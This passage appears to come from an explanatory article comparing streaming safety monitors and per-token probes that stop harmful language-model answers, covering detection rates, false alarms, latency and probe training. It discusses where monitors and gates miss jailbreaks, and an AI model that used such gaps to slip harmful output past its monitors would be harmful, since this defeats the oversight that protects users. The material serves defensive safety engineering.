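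AERIC's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. Its AUROC was 0.714 on a set of conversations and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, but the confidence intervals overlap. These figures are based on the score at the end of the answer, so they don't show how early the monitor could have acted.

A separate test used harmful requests and counted how often the monitor stopped the answer:

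| Requests and answering model | Stopped within 8 tokens (%) | Stopped within 64 tokens (%) | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B within 64 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 34.4 | 46.6 | 32.8 |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 7.2 |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 67.6 | 73.6 | 29.6 |

Between 74 and 93 per cent of AERIC's stops came within the first eight tokens. Since these requests are openly harmful, a gate before generation might have caught many of them.

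The comparison with the guard model is also hard to interpret. The test counts every stop as a success, even if the model was refusing the request, so a guard that judges the answer loses credit for correctly letting a refusal continue. AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10 per cent of safe answers in the calibration data, while the guard used its standard settings. With 999,000 acceptable requests, a 10 per cent rate would interrupt almost 100,000 answers. The AERIC paper treats the monitor as a warning signal and leaves open whether the system should then stop, ask a question or switch to a more cautious reply.

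Other monitors run a single probe on each token. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) report that a probe on one middle layer takes less than a millisecond per token and reproduces most decisions of a strong guard model. They describe it as optimised for latency rather than accuracy. Because the probe runs on every token, whereas a gate checks only once, total checking time grows with the length of the answer. At 0.5 ms per token, checking a 300-token answer adds 150 ms if none of the work overlaps with decoding.

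Training such a probe is difficult because most datasets label only the whole answer. A harmful answer often begins with harmless words, and labelling every token "unsafe" would teach the probe to flag them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the technology company Ant Group, addresses this by giving more weight to tokens that already have a high predicted risk. The weight of token t is

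αₜ = softmax(β × pₜ / T),

where pₜ is its predicted risk, T controls how sharply the weights differ, and softmax makes the weights sum to one. Suppose four tokens have risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, with β = 1 and T = 0.2. The last token gets 94 per cent of the weight, so the "unsafe" label has little effect on the harmless opening. Early in training, when the predictions are nearly equal and unreliable, β is close to 0 and all tokens count about equally.

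SingProbe also scores the intent of the request, so one probe could serve as both gate and monitor. Its developers found that it added less than 0.5 per cent to serving time in their own implementation. They also adapted it to 29 open models.

A monitor can check an answer after each sentence instead of each token, as *SentGuard* (2026) does, which gives the guard a complete thought to judge. The model writes the next sentence during the check, and the user sees each sentence only after the guard has approved it. With a first sentence of 20 tokens and a TPOT of 10 ms, the user would wait about 0.2 seconds longer for the first text, plus the time for the check. A monitor can often judge an answer before it is complete. In *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a monitor trained for incomplete answers reached a macro F1 above 95 per cent after seeing 18 per cent of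 the answer on average.

How much a monitor adds to a gate depends on whether the two miss the same requests. Suppose a gate flags 720 of 1,000 jailbreaks, close to Doda's result on Llama, and the model would answer the other 280. A monitor that stops 60 per cent of those answers leaves 112. If the jailbreaks that the gate misses are also harder for the monitor to detect, and it stops only 30 per cent of the answers, 196 remain. The AERIC experiments did not include a gate, so an operator would have to measure this overlap before relying on the monitor as a backup.
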